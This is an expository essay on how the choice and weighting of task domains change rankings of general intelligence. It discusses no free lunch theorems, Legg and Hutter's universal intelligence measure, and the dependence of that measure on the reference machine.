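# Choosing the domains on which general intelligence is measured

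## What it means to compare minds across domains

General intelligence is the ability of a person, animal or machine to do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. AI researchers contrast it with narrow skill, and their stock example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers. Superhuman narrow skill is common. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples of bats, which interpret sonar better than people do, and calculators, which are better at arithmetic.

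A calculator is better than a person at arithmetic, but nobody ranks it above a person in general intelligence, because the person is better at nearly everything else. Such a comparison requires someone to choose a list of tasks and decide how much each one counts. Almost any list would rank the person above the calculator, but the ranking of two people or two AI systems can depend on the list. *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) observes that AI researchers have spent far more effort on building tests than on examining the domains those tests cover.

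### Three definitions and the lists they need

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) condense psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". "Environments" covers situations, tasks and problems, such as a chess match or a tax return. The definition does not specify which environments belong in the range. Legg and Hutter knew this, and when discussing cultural bias in human tests they call the problem of how to weight performance in different areas "fundamental". Their formal measure addresses it by giving simpler environments more weight.

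In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "efficient cross-domain optimization" as a definition of intelligence. Optimization here means steering events towards outcomes the agent prefers, and efficiency means doing so with few resources. "Cross-domain" excludes animals skilled at only one task. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb inside it. Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), explains why skill at chess alone would be an inadequate measure. A measure confined to legal moves would miss creative real-life solutions, such as snatching the opponent's queen off the board. A commenter named Toby asked which problem domains Yudkowsky had in mind, since he could hardly mean all of them.

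What it means to compare minds across domains is still unsettled. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the concept is meaningful but admits that there is no mature formal theory of generality and no way yet to quantify "challenges and environments". Another page of the supplement, *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, describes smarter-than-human AI as AI that would beat the most competent humans in "a fair comparison across a wide range of tricky tasks", but someone still has to decide what makes the comparison fair.

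Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this definition. This wording leaves open how many exceptions "virtually" allows and whose interest counts. Wilks (2019) reports that Bostrom concedes that another of his wordings, "many very general cognitive domains", is vague.

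Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 replied. In hindsight, they write, it might have been better to specify whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. The first reading gives every profession equal weight, so harpsichord making counts as much as truck driving, while the second weights professions by how many people work in them, so harpsichord making hardly counts. A machine could satisfy either reading without satisfying the other.

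### Terms and running examples

A *domain* is a family of tasks that draw on shared knowledge and rules. The *domain set* is the list of domains a measure covers, and the *weighting* is each domain's share of the total. A mind's *profile* is its score in each domain, and its *aggregate score* is the single number that combines them. The psychologist David Wechsler, whose tests became the standard ones for adults, wanted examiners to report a profile alongside the overall IQ. He also objected to the domain set of older tests, which he thought leaned too heavily on verbal skill, putting deaf people and speakers of other languages at a disadvantage.

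*Cognitive architecture* means how a mind is built: its memory, search method, learning method, built-in assumptions and senses. Computer scientists often reserve the phrase for programs meant to cover a broad range of tasks. Langley et al. (2009) describe these as nearly the opposite of expert systems, which are skilled in one narrow setting. Here the phrase applies to brains as well. Architecture affects test scores in ways that a tester can easily miss. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a test built on visual patterns would underestimate their intelligence.

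Four domains serve as examples throughout. Chess is a board game with fixed rules in which both players see the whole board. Mathematics here means finding proofs. Drug smuggling is moving illegal drugs past people who are looking for them. Counterterrorism is finding and stopping people who plan attacks in secret. The first two are the formal pair, and the last two are the practical pair.

### Three minds, four domains

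The usual way to get an aggregate score is a weighted average. If a mind's scores are x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, and the weights w₁ to w₄ are not negative and add up to 1, the aggregate is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄. Here are scores out of 100 for three invented minds, with their equally weighted aggregates in the final column.

| Mind | Chess | Mathematics | Smuggling | Counterterrorism | Equal-weight average |
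|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 20 | 25 | 57.5 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| C | 96 | 92 | 80 | 80 | 87 |

B's average is slightly higher than A's. If a second board game replaces counterterrorism, and each mind scores the same on it as in chess, A's average rises to 75 and B's falls to 53.75. Neither mind has changed, and both lists have four equally weighted domains.

Changing the weights can also reverse the ranking, even with the same list of domains. A is 45 points ahead in each formal domain and 50 points behind in each practical one. If the two formal domains together get a share w of the weight, A leads when 45w is greater than 50(1 − w), or when w exceeds 50/95, about 53%. A tester who gives formal reasoning 55% of the weight will therefore call A more intelligent, and one who splits the weight evenly will call B more intelligent, though neither has clearly made a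 mistake.

The ranking of real systems also depends on how domains are weighted. *Dual Exam* (2026) is a benchmark that compares ten AI agents on 1,088 items in physical, digital, social and scientific domains. Its main index weights the domains by how many items each contains, "not domain importance", so physical tasks make up 48% of the total and scientific tasks 10%. When all four domains are weighted equally, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rises from sixth place to second. Part of the reason seems to be that it has the second-best science score, and equal weighting raises science from 10% of the total to 25%. GPT 6 Astra ranks first under both weightings, but it leads only nine of the fifteen reporting categories. DeepSeek leads the life sciences category, so a buyer who cared only about that field would choose it.

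The weights given to different capabilities sometimes have little effect on how AI systems rank. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) matches the capability profiles of six AI systems to 18 work activities, each of which requires the capabilities in different proportions. This amounts to trying many weightings on the same six profiles, and the ranking changed very little. The systems differed from one another far more than the weightings did.

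Mind C scores higher than A and B in all four domains, so it beats them under every weighting. One mind *dominates* another if it scores at least as well in every domain and better in at least one, and no weighting can then put it behind. When neither of two minds dominates the other, each comes out ahead under some weighting, such as one that puts all the weight on a domain where it scores higher. Dominance therefore ranks C above A and B but leaves A and B unranked relative to each other. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial ordering, and Yudkowsky allowed in the 2008 follow-up that a partial ordering of intelligences might be the best one could get.

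*Superintelligent*, by Yudkowsky et al., defines a superintelligence in nearly these terms, as a mind that is either far better than all humans or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. The second option covers games like tic-tac-toe, where even perfect play only draws against a competent human. This definition doesn't require weighting the domains, but it does depend on which domains are listed. If we add a fifth domain in which C does very badly and B does passably, C no longer dominates B. Splitting a domain can have the same effect, because a chess score of 96 might hide a weakness in fast games. Neither change can make one mind dominate another if each already leads in some domain, because a longer list doesn't remove those leads.

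*Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist*, a 2020 essay, argues that general intelligence is an arbitrary construction because anyone can always invent another task, so no test is ever complete. Kasparov, for example, was the best chess player in the world but not the best at Go or bridge, so he looks less exceptional with each game added to the test. These premises are right, but the conclusion seems too strong. C beats A on every list drawn from these four domains, and a longer list would reverse that result only if it included tasks at which A is better. Deciding whether such tasks exist, and whether anyone has reason to care about them, requires evidence and argument about those tasks.

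### Scores in different domains have no common unit

The table treats a point in smuggling as equal to a point in chess, but there is no basis for equating them. Suppose the examiners first defined 100 in smuggling as the best record of any smuggler so far, then redefined it as the best possible result, which they estimate to be twice as good. Every smuggling score would halve, with A dropping from 20 to 10 and B from 70 to 35. The equal-weight averages would become 55 for A and 51.25 for B, so A would overtake B only because the examiners changed what the top mark means.

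Multiplying all the scores in one domain by a constant k has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying that domain's weight by k. Halving the smuggling scores was therefore the same as giving smuggling half the weight of each other domain, so "equal weights" has a meaning only once someone has fixed the units of the scores.

Even a single domain can be measured on rival scales. If a chess score is the percentage of points a player would take from some fixed opponent, going from 50 to 95 is a gain of 45, and going from 95 to 99 is a gain of 4. On the Elo scale, which chess federations use for their ratings, the first step is worth about 510 points and the second nearly 290. *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* tries a third scale, the computing power needed to beat the player. Mac Hack VI examined about 16,000 positions a second when it beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1967,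 and Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, could examine 200 million. On this scale, Kasparov scores more than 10,000 times as high as Dreyfus. If raw numbers like these were averaged with three scores out of 100, the result would depend almost entirely on chess.

Psychologists make scores from different domains comparable by scoring people against one another. An IQ of 100 is the average of a reference group, and the spread of the group's scores sets the size of a point. Legg and Hutter don't use this approach for machines, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population keeps changing as technology improves. The approach also weights domains implicitly, because dividing by the spread makes a given difference count for more where the group's scores are close together. Adding a few new members to the group can therefore change the weights for everyone.

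Multiplying scores instead of adding them solves part of the problem, because rescaling one domain no longer changes the ranking. If every smuggling score halves, every mind's product halves too. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* has a toy model of this kind, in which a mind's power is the product of its social, spatial and scientific scores, so a very low score on any of them greatly reduces its power. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, to the ten equally weighted domains of *A Definition of AGI* (2025). With the geometric mean, B's lead over A in the original table grows from 2.5 points to about 13, because A's two low scores lower its average more.

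The drawback of multiplying scores is that the result depends on where zero is set. A single zero would make the whole product zero, so the coherence measure includes a small constant of one millionth. A system with full marks in nine domains and nothing in the tenth then gets about 25%, where an ordinary average would give it 90%. With a constant of one thousandth, it would get about 50%. There is no obvious way to choose between the two constants.

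Yudkowsky himself suggested the rarity of success as a common unit. This is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, expressed in bits, with one bit for each halving. Toby, the commenter, replied with a counterexample. A string of ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ must be all zeros or all ones, so producing one scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. Far more strings of that length play as a pleasant song, so producing one of those scores lower, yet it is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task is easy only for a solver who sees the pattern, and that a solver guessing at random would find it the harder of the two. That seems right, but it means that the bits measure how rare success is, while difficulty depends partly on the solver's architecture.

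The economist Robin Hanson suggested borrowing from economists, who have long compared unlike outputs, usually by market price. Yudkowsky objected that this only leaves the valuing to traders: "A society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations." Prices would also be an odd way to compare the four domains here, because illegality makes smuggling profitable and most proofs sell for nothing.

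## Why giving every possible problem equal weight settles nothing

If every possible problem is given the same weight to avoid picking favourites, all minds tie, including ones that learn nothing. The *no free lunch theorems*, a group of results from the 1990s, prove this for learning from examples and for searching for a good option.

### Every guessing rule is right half the time

Suppose a function f assigns 0 or 1 to each of two points, a and b. A predictor sees f(a) and has to guess f(b). There are four possible functions and four possible rules for guessing.

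| Rule | f(a)=0, f(b)=0 | f(a)=0, f(b)=1 | f(a)=1, f(b)=0 | f(a)=1, f(b)=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Always guess 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Copy f(a) | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Guess the opposite of f(a) | wrong | right | right | wrong |

Every rule is right on exactly two of the four functions. If the predictor sees f(a) = 0, two functions are still possible, and they have opposite values at b, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true if the predictor sees f(a) = 1, which makes two right answers in total. A predictor that tosses a coin also gets two right on average.

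Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a slightly larger example, in which someone predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule is right every day in one history, wrong every day in another, wrong on one day in three histories, and wrong on two days in the remaining three. This is because, for any given rule, each pattern of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history. The rules therefore have the same spread of scores as well as the same average.

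Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this result for learning. An algorithm sees some labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and is scored by its error on other cases. The examples it has seen are excluded because it could get them right just by remembering them. The proof also requires a suitable way of scoring errors, such as one point per wrong label, and equal weight for every possible way of labelling the cases. Under these conditions, loosely speaking, "as many" labellings favour one algorithm as favour the other, whichever two are compared.

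Cross-validation is the standard practice of testing several algorithms on held-back data and keeping the most accurate. Wolpert showed that even keeping the least accurate one works just as well when every labelling counts equally.

Schaffer (1994) had argued in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* that a learner that does better than chance in some situations must do worse than chance, by the same total amount, in others. In the table, the copying rule scores half a point more than a coin toss on each function whose two values match, and half a point less on each of the other two.

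Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, where an algorithm tries options one at a time and finds out the value of each. Averaged over every possible assignment of values to options, all search algorithms perform equally. An algorithm that looks for the highest point by climbing towards better neighbours does no better on average than one that picks points at random, or even one that heads downhill. The result holds if there are finitely many options and possible values, repeat visits to an option don't count, and performance depends only on the values found, not on running time.

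If the domain set contained every possible prediction problem at equal weight, mind C would tie with A and B, even though it dominates both in the earlier table. It would also tie with a rule that always guesses 0.

### An environment built to defeat one predictor

Another argument often goes by the same name, although it involves no averaging. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, takes any predictor that a computer could run and constructs an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that it gets wrong at every step. The first bit is the opposite of the predictor's first guess, and each later bit is the opposite of its guess after seeing all the previous bits. The program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to flip each guess.

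Randomness helps the predictor only a little, because the builder can pick whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss. Similarly, smugglers can evade a customs inspector who opens vehicles by a fixed rule once they work out the rule, while opening vehicles at random prevents this but catches only a random share of the smugglers.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam wanted to show that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Some mathematical predictors do learn every computable pattern, but no computer can run them.

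The two arguments have different consequences for ranking minds. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls averaging results "measure-relative", because they depend on how the possible situations are weighted, and results like Putnam's "absolute", because they don't. The averaging theorems make all predictors equal, whereas Putnam's argument allows one predictor to be strictly better than another, if a predictor counts as learning a sequence when it eventually stops making mistakes on it.

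You can improve on any predictor by taking a sequence it can't learn and building a new predictor with two modes, one that copies the old predictor and one that outputs that sequence. The new predictor changes mode after every mistake. If either mode would eventually stop making mistakes on a sequence, so will the new predictor. It therefore dominates the old one, because it learns everything the old one did and at least one more sequence. The same method can improve on the new predictor, so there is no best one. Belot also shows that every predictor has an "evil twin", made by reversing all its guesses, which learns none of the same sequences, so neither dominates the other.

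Wider coverage also requires a longer program. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate must itself be about n bits long. He allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, so faster computers would not remove the requirement.

### Armstrong's claim and the word "most"

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong writes in *General intelligence test* that "truly general intelligence is impossible" because the no free lunch theorems show that no algorithm does well in every environment. He adds in brackets that a smarter being could always design an environment to penalise a particular algorithm. This constructed-failure argument is enough to support his claim by itself, because one bad environment refutes "every", whatever weight that environment gets. The designer needs only a copy of the algorithm and a way to reverse its guesses,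 so it doesn't have to be smarter.

Armstrong doesn't think this rules out general intelligence in the ordinary sense, which he describes as performing well in most or almost all environments. His later post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, calls the theorems "uninteresting" for this reason. But replacing "every" with "most" doesn't avoid the averaging theorems. If all sequences of 100 bits count equally, any predictor gets 60 or more bits right on just under 3% of them. No predictor does well in most environments under equal weighting, so "most" has to mean most under some other weighting, and Armstrong doesn't give one.

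One commenter on *General intelligence test* imagined a world with the law "That which has happened before is less likely to happen again". Humans would behave stupidly there, and the commenter asked what use a definition of intelligence is if nothing satisfies it. Another replied that the theorems are only relevant if such worlds count. In evolutionary computing, where programs improve candidate solutions by breeding from the best ones, the equivalent would be a problem on which breeding from the worst works better. The second commenter saw good reasons to think such cases can't arise in important classes of problems, and wondered whether such a world is physically possible.

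This is a strong objection to the averaging argument, which works only if backwards worlds count as much as ours. It is weaker against the constructed-failure argument, because opponents who study someone's habits and exploit them are quite ordinary. Still, expecting some failures against such opponents gives us no reason to think that all minds are equally good.

### A problem that only a tiny specialist can solve

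Yudkowsky gives an example of a very small program that beats any general intelligence at one task. A hash function turns a string of characters into a scrambled code, called a hash. Computing the hash is easy, but if the function is secure, nobody can work back from the hash to the string. Someone picks a long random string, computes its hash, and builds a program that contains the string and prints it on request. When asked which string has that hash, the program prints the right answer, which a superintelligence confined to the physical universe couldn't find without looking inside the program or tricking someone into revealing the string.

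Yudkowsky accepts that no intelligence is perfectly general, but he still considers it remarkable how much humans can learn that chimpanzees can't. Humans have brains only about three times as large as chimpanzees' and can work out special relativity and build skyscrapers, though evolution prepared them for neither. Their inability to reverse a hash doesn't make this range less remarkable, so he rejects the conclusion that minds merely lie on a continuum of solving more and more problems.

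Yudkowsky's reply holds up well in terms of scores. The hash task does prevent a superintelligence from dominating the little program, but humans and chimpanzees both score zero on it, so adding it to a test shrinks the gap between their averages without reversing it. There is a different hash task for every long string, though, and adding enough of them could make the gap as small as anyone liked. The reply therefore also relies on giving such tasks little weight, which seems easy to justify because a system can only succeed at one by already having the answer.

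### Real problems have structure

The main reply to the averaging theorems is that the problems people face are not a random sample of all possible problems. In the two-point case, suppose the two functions that take the same value at both points get a weight of 0.4 each, and the other two get 0.1 each. Copying now scores 0.8, guessing the opposite scores 0.2, and the two constant rules score 0.5. Wolpert and Macready likewise describe an algorithm's expected score as the sum, over all problems, of its result on each problem times that problem's probability. An algorithm does well when it is "aligned" with the problems it meets.

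Equal weighting is a bad match for any real set of problems, because almost all possible data has no pattern. Mathematicians measure this by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. At most one string of bits in 1,024 has a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string. Chess, mathematics and anything else with learnable regularities would therefore get almost none of the weight.

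Rao, Gordon and Spears make a similar criticism of Schaffer's law in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995). They accept that the law is true, but say its way of adding up performance is relevant "only in a uniformly random universe". In such a universe, someone who had seen a million 1s in a row would still have to give even odds that the next digit is a 1. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that anyone who uses it to declare all algorithms equivalent must justify that assumption.

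In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested how far real data departs from randomness. They compressed two datasets with an ordinary compression program, then randomly shuffled the contents and compressed them again.

| Dataset | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
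| LibriSpeech (recorded speech) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

If the review dataset had been a uniformly random file, the chance of it compressing this far would have been below 1 in 10 to the power of 1,292,913,987. But almost any regularity in a large file, even an inefficient format, would make the chance similarly small. The compressed sizes after shuffling are better evidence, because shuffling keeps the format and destroys the order. Shuffling more than doubles the compressed size of the reviews but adds only about 16% to that of the speech.

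Compressibility shows that each dataset has some structure, but not that one learner can exploit the structure of many different datasets, so Goldblum and colleagues tested that separately. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web links, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small image-recognition networks on the resulting images. These networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which makes no sense for columns in a table, yet they learned to classify the data well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to a preference for simple solutions, because a mathematical bound based on simplicity alone came close to the measured error.

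They found the same preference in language models. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assign probabilities to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which is (2 + i) × i for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probabilities fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and the larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random settings and no training produced simple repeating sequences far more often than chance would, so their preference can't have come from training data.

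Goldblum and colleagues also calculated how well someone could choose a learning method by trying many of them. If a researcher tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best, there is a more than 99% probability that its error on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones. The calculation assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the held-back ones, so it supports picking a model for airline delays by testing it on airline delays, but doesn't show how well that model would catch terrorists.

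These experiments make it hard to defend equal weighting as a description of real problems. They also somewhat support the idea that one mind can be good at many things. But the evidence is biased, because researchers tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find patterns. A smuggler's past routes might be much less compressible than such data, particularly if he is trying to be unpredictable.

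### Structure alone doesn't choose the weights

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and he has never claimed that the world is uniformly random. He also argues that showing the real distribution to be non-uniform isn't enough to determine which algorithm to use. In the two-point case, someone could give a weight of 0.4 to each of the two functions whose values differ. Guessing the opposite would then score 0.8 and copying would score 0.2. That weighting has as much structure as the one that favours copying, and averaging over all possible weightings brings back the tie.

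A preference for simple data is an assumption about the distribution of problems, as Wolpert points out. Goldblum and colleagues can reply that they have evidence about which kind of structure is common, and Wolpert's theorems don't count against evidence. Legg and Hutter's weighting by simplicity makes a similar assumption and needs its own defence.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think machine learning already has a reasonable way to handle this. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that specifies which kinds of pattern to consider. Researchers can't prove that such an algorithm works everywhere, but they can prove that it does well relative to the model they gave it. Similarly, a test designer can state a weighting of the problems and claim only that one mind beats another under that weighting.

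The designer still has to justify the weighting, and the finding that real problems have structure is too general to help, because chess and counterterrorism both contain patterns that a mind can learn. The ranking of minds A and B reverses when the weight of the formal domains passes 53%, and the compressibility of data gives no reason to choose 55% over 50%.

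## Weighting tasks by how simple they are to describe

Legg and Hutter's measure, *universal intelligence*, includes every environment that a computer could simulate, and it halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. The lengths of computer programs fix all the weights, so nobody has to decide how much chess matters compared with counterterrorism. However, those lengths depend on the choice of computer, and a different computer can reverse the ranking.

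### The formula

An environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Chess fits the same scheme, with moves as actions and a reward for winning.

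The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- E contains all environments that a computer program can generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The program may specify probabilities, so games of chance count.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, its shortest program's length in bits. The program has to run on some particular *reference machine*, which is a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer if it gets the right code.
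- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth.

The programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

Legg and Hutter work out how a few simple agents would rank. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest regularities. A basic learner does better by keeping a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, and a learner that also remembers the previous step does better still. Deep Blue ranks below the basic learner, since chess is only one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter designed and that no computer can run, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by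 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer can calculate the score. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. A search can therefore find short programs, which give upper limits on K, but it can't always show that nothing shorter exists. The score is also a sum of infinitely many terms.

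### Why simpler environments count more

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite, so the weights have to shrink somehow. Legg and Hutter give more complex environments less weight because they consider Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, part of intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an IQ test. In another example, a questioner points at twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note after each yes and keeping it after each no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player always says yes, not knowing that the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent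 player who had missed the pattern might survive by luck, but Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards good reasoning on average, even though such reasoning sometimes fails.

The weight of an environment depends on how complex it is to describe, not on how difficult it is. For example, an intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal does seem to have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe on limited evidence, while the weights determine how much each task contributes to a score. A test can reward good use of the razor without giving a 10-bit game a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit game. It could give equal weight to each level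 of complexity up to some limit.

The formula also leaves out the resources an agent uses to think, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes. Legg and Hutter did this deliberately, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Yudkowsky's definition, which requires efficiency, would favour the rat. The omission affects which domains look hard, because an agent with unlimited computing time could play perfect chess by searching every possible game.

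### The same agents on two machines

Suppose there are only three environments. Machines M and N are both universal, but they use different programming languages, so the shortest program for each environment has a different length on M than on N.

| Environment | Bits on M | Weight on M | Bits on N | Weight on N | Agent X earns | Agent Y earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
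| 2 | 4 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0039 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On machine M, agent X scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.5 + 0.0039 × 0.1, or about 0.257, and Y scores about 0.060. On machine N the scores are swapped, although both agents earn the same rewards as before. The choice of machine therefore determines whether X is rated more than four times as intelligent as Y or less than a quarter as intelligent.

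The usual reassurance is the *invariance theorem*. Machine N can run any program written for M if it first gets an interpreter, a program that makes N imitate M. The shortest program for anything on N is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest on M, where c is the length of the interpreter and is the same for every environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the theorem and acknowledges that universal machines are not unique. It then follows common practice and fixes one as its reference for the rest of the paper.

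The theorem is very useful for some purposes. If a file has a complexity of a million bits, an uncertainty of a few hundred bits hardly matters. The theorem also helps with prediction. When an ideal predictor based on 2^(−K) weights predicts an infinite sequence generated by a program, the limit on its total number of mistakes is proportional to the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

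The theorem gives much less protection to a ranking. In the table, c is at least 6, because the shortest program for environment 1 grows from 2 bits to 8. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so with c = 6 in both directions, any weight can rise or fall by a factor of up to 64. The theorem therefore guarantees that X also leads on machine N only if X outscores Y by more than 4,096 to one on machine M. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) points out that the constant is as large as the code for an interpreter. If that code took 1,000 bits, the theorem would allow weights to change by a factor of about 10 to the power of 301. The measure also puts most of its weight on environments with very short programs, where a fixed number of extra bits makes the most difference.

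Legg and Hutter said in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, and they found that the ranking of their simple example agents wasn't very sensitive to natural choices of reference machine.

### Machines that make any agent look brilliant

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine how bad an unlucky choice could be and describe their answer as "entirely negative". The "prior" in the title is the set of weights an agent or a measure assigns to environments before any evidence comes in.

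Their simplest construction starts from AIXI's first action, whatever that is. They define an environment in which this action leads to a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, which they call heaven. They give this environment 99.9% of the weight and divide all the other weights by 1,000. The result is still a legitimate universal weighting because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

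A similar trick can give a high score to any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter build an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to that policy, but permanently cuts off its reward at the first deviation. If this environment gets enough weight, the policy scores almost as high as any agent could. They call the weighting a "dogmatic prior" because an AIXI agent that used it would follow the policy to avoid losing all future reward, and would deviate only if the policy's expected reward were already very low.

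These machines can resemble ordinary ones in some respects. Dividing a weight by 1,000 has the same effect as adding about ten bits to a program, so the rigged version of the AIXI example adds only about ten bits to the program for each ordinary environment. The problem comes from one strange environment whose program has become extremely short.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If one agent does better somewhere, the two must act differently after some sequence of events. An environment can reproduce that sequence, then give full reward forever for the weaker agent's action and nothing for the other agent's. Mind C beats A and B in all four example domains, but over all computable environments it doesn't dominate even an agent that presses the same button forever.

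### How to choose a machine

One could object that nobody would use these machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural, but it is hard to define "natural" without relying on a machine somebody has already picked. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who treated universal machines as imitating one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for the proportions in which the machines would stabilize, but no such proportions exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short interpreter, and vice versa. Leike and Hutter object that this moves the choice to the standard machine. A recent paper on prediction, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), offers what it calls a partial answer. If some classes of machine do have properties that are desirable for learning, those classes can't allow arbitrary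 weights, which narrows the search but doesn't identify a particular machine.

*From Grind to Grasp* summarises a more practical approach by Sunehag and Hutter. They started from one machine and studied how to build better ones, on which highly useful programs are short. A tester could likewise give short codes to useful environments. But someone would have to decide what is useful, and a customs service and a chess federation would build different machines because they need different things.

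*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice that people converge on because they expect others to. Anything else a person knows, including a favourite programming language, then goes in as a separate input, so its influence is explicit in the mathematics. With a suitable machine the hidden constants stay small, and the exact choice matters little for the paper's purpose, which is to set limits on a learner's errors. Small constants are not enough for ranking agents, because a constant of 6 was enough to reverse the order of X and Y. Agreeing on a machine would still let two laboratories get the same score for the same agent.

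*Realism about the external world* (2026) offers a stricter defence, arguing that a theory should predict only what holds for every universal machine, as theorems in this branch of mathematics do. Applying that rule to intelligence would leave no rankings. One agent outranks another on every machine only if no environment favours the other, and Leike and Hutter's result on dominance rules this out for any two agents whose differences affect their rewards.

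The most workable option therefore seems to be choosing a simple machine and stating which one. A few people have tested whether rankings on such machines agree well enough in practice.

### The anytime test and the AIQ

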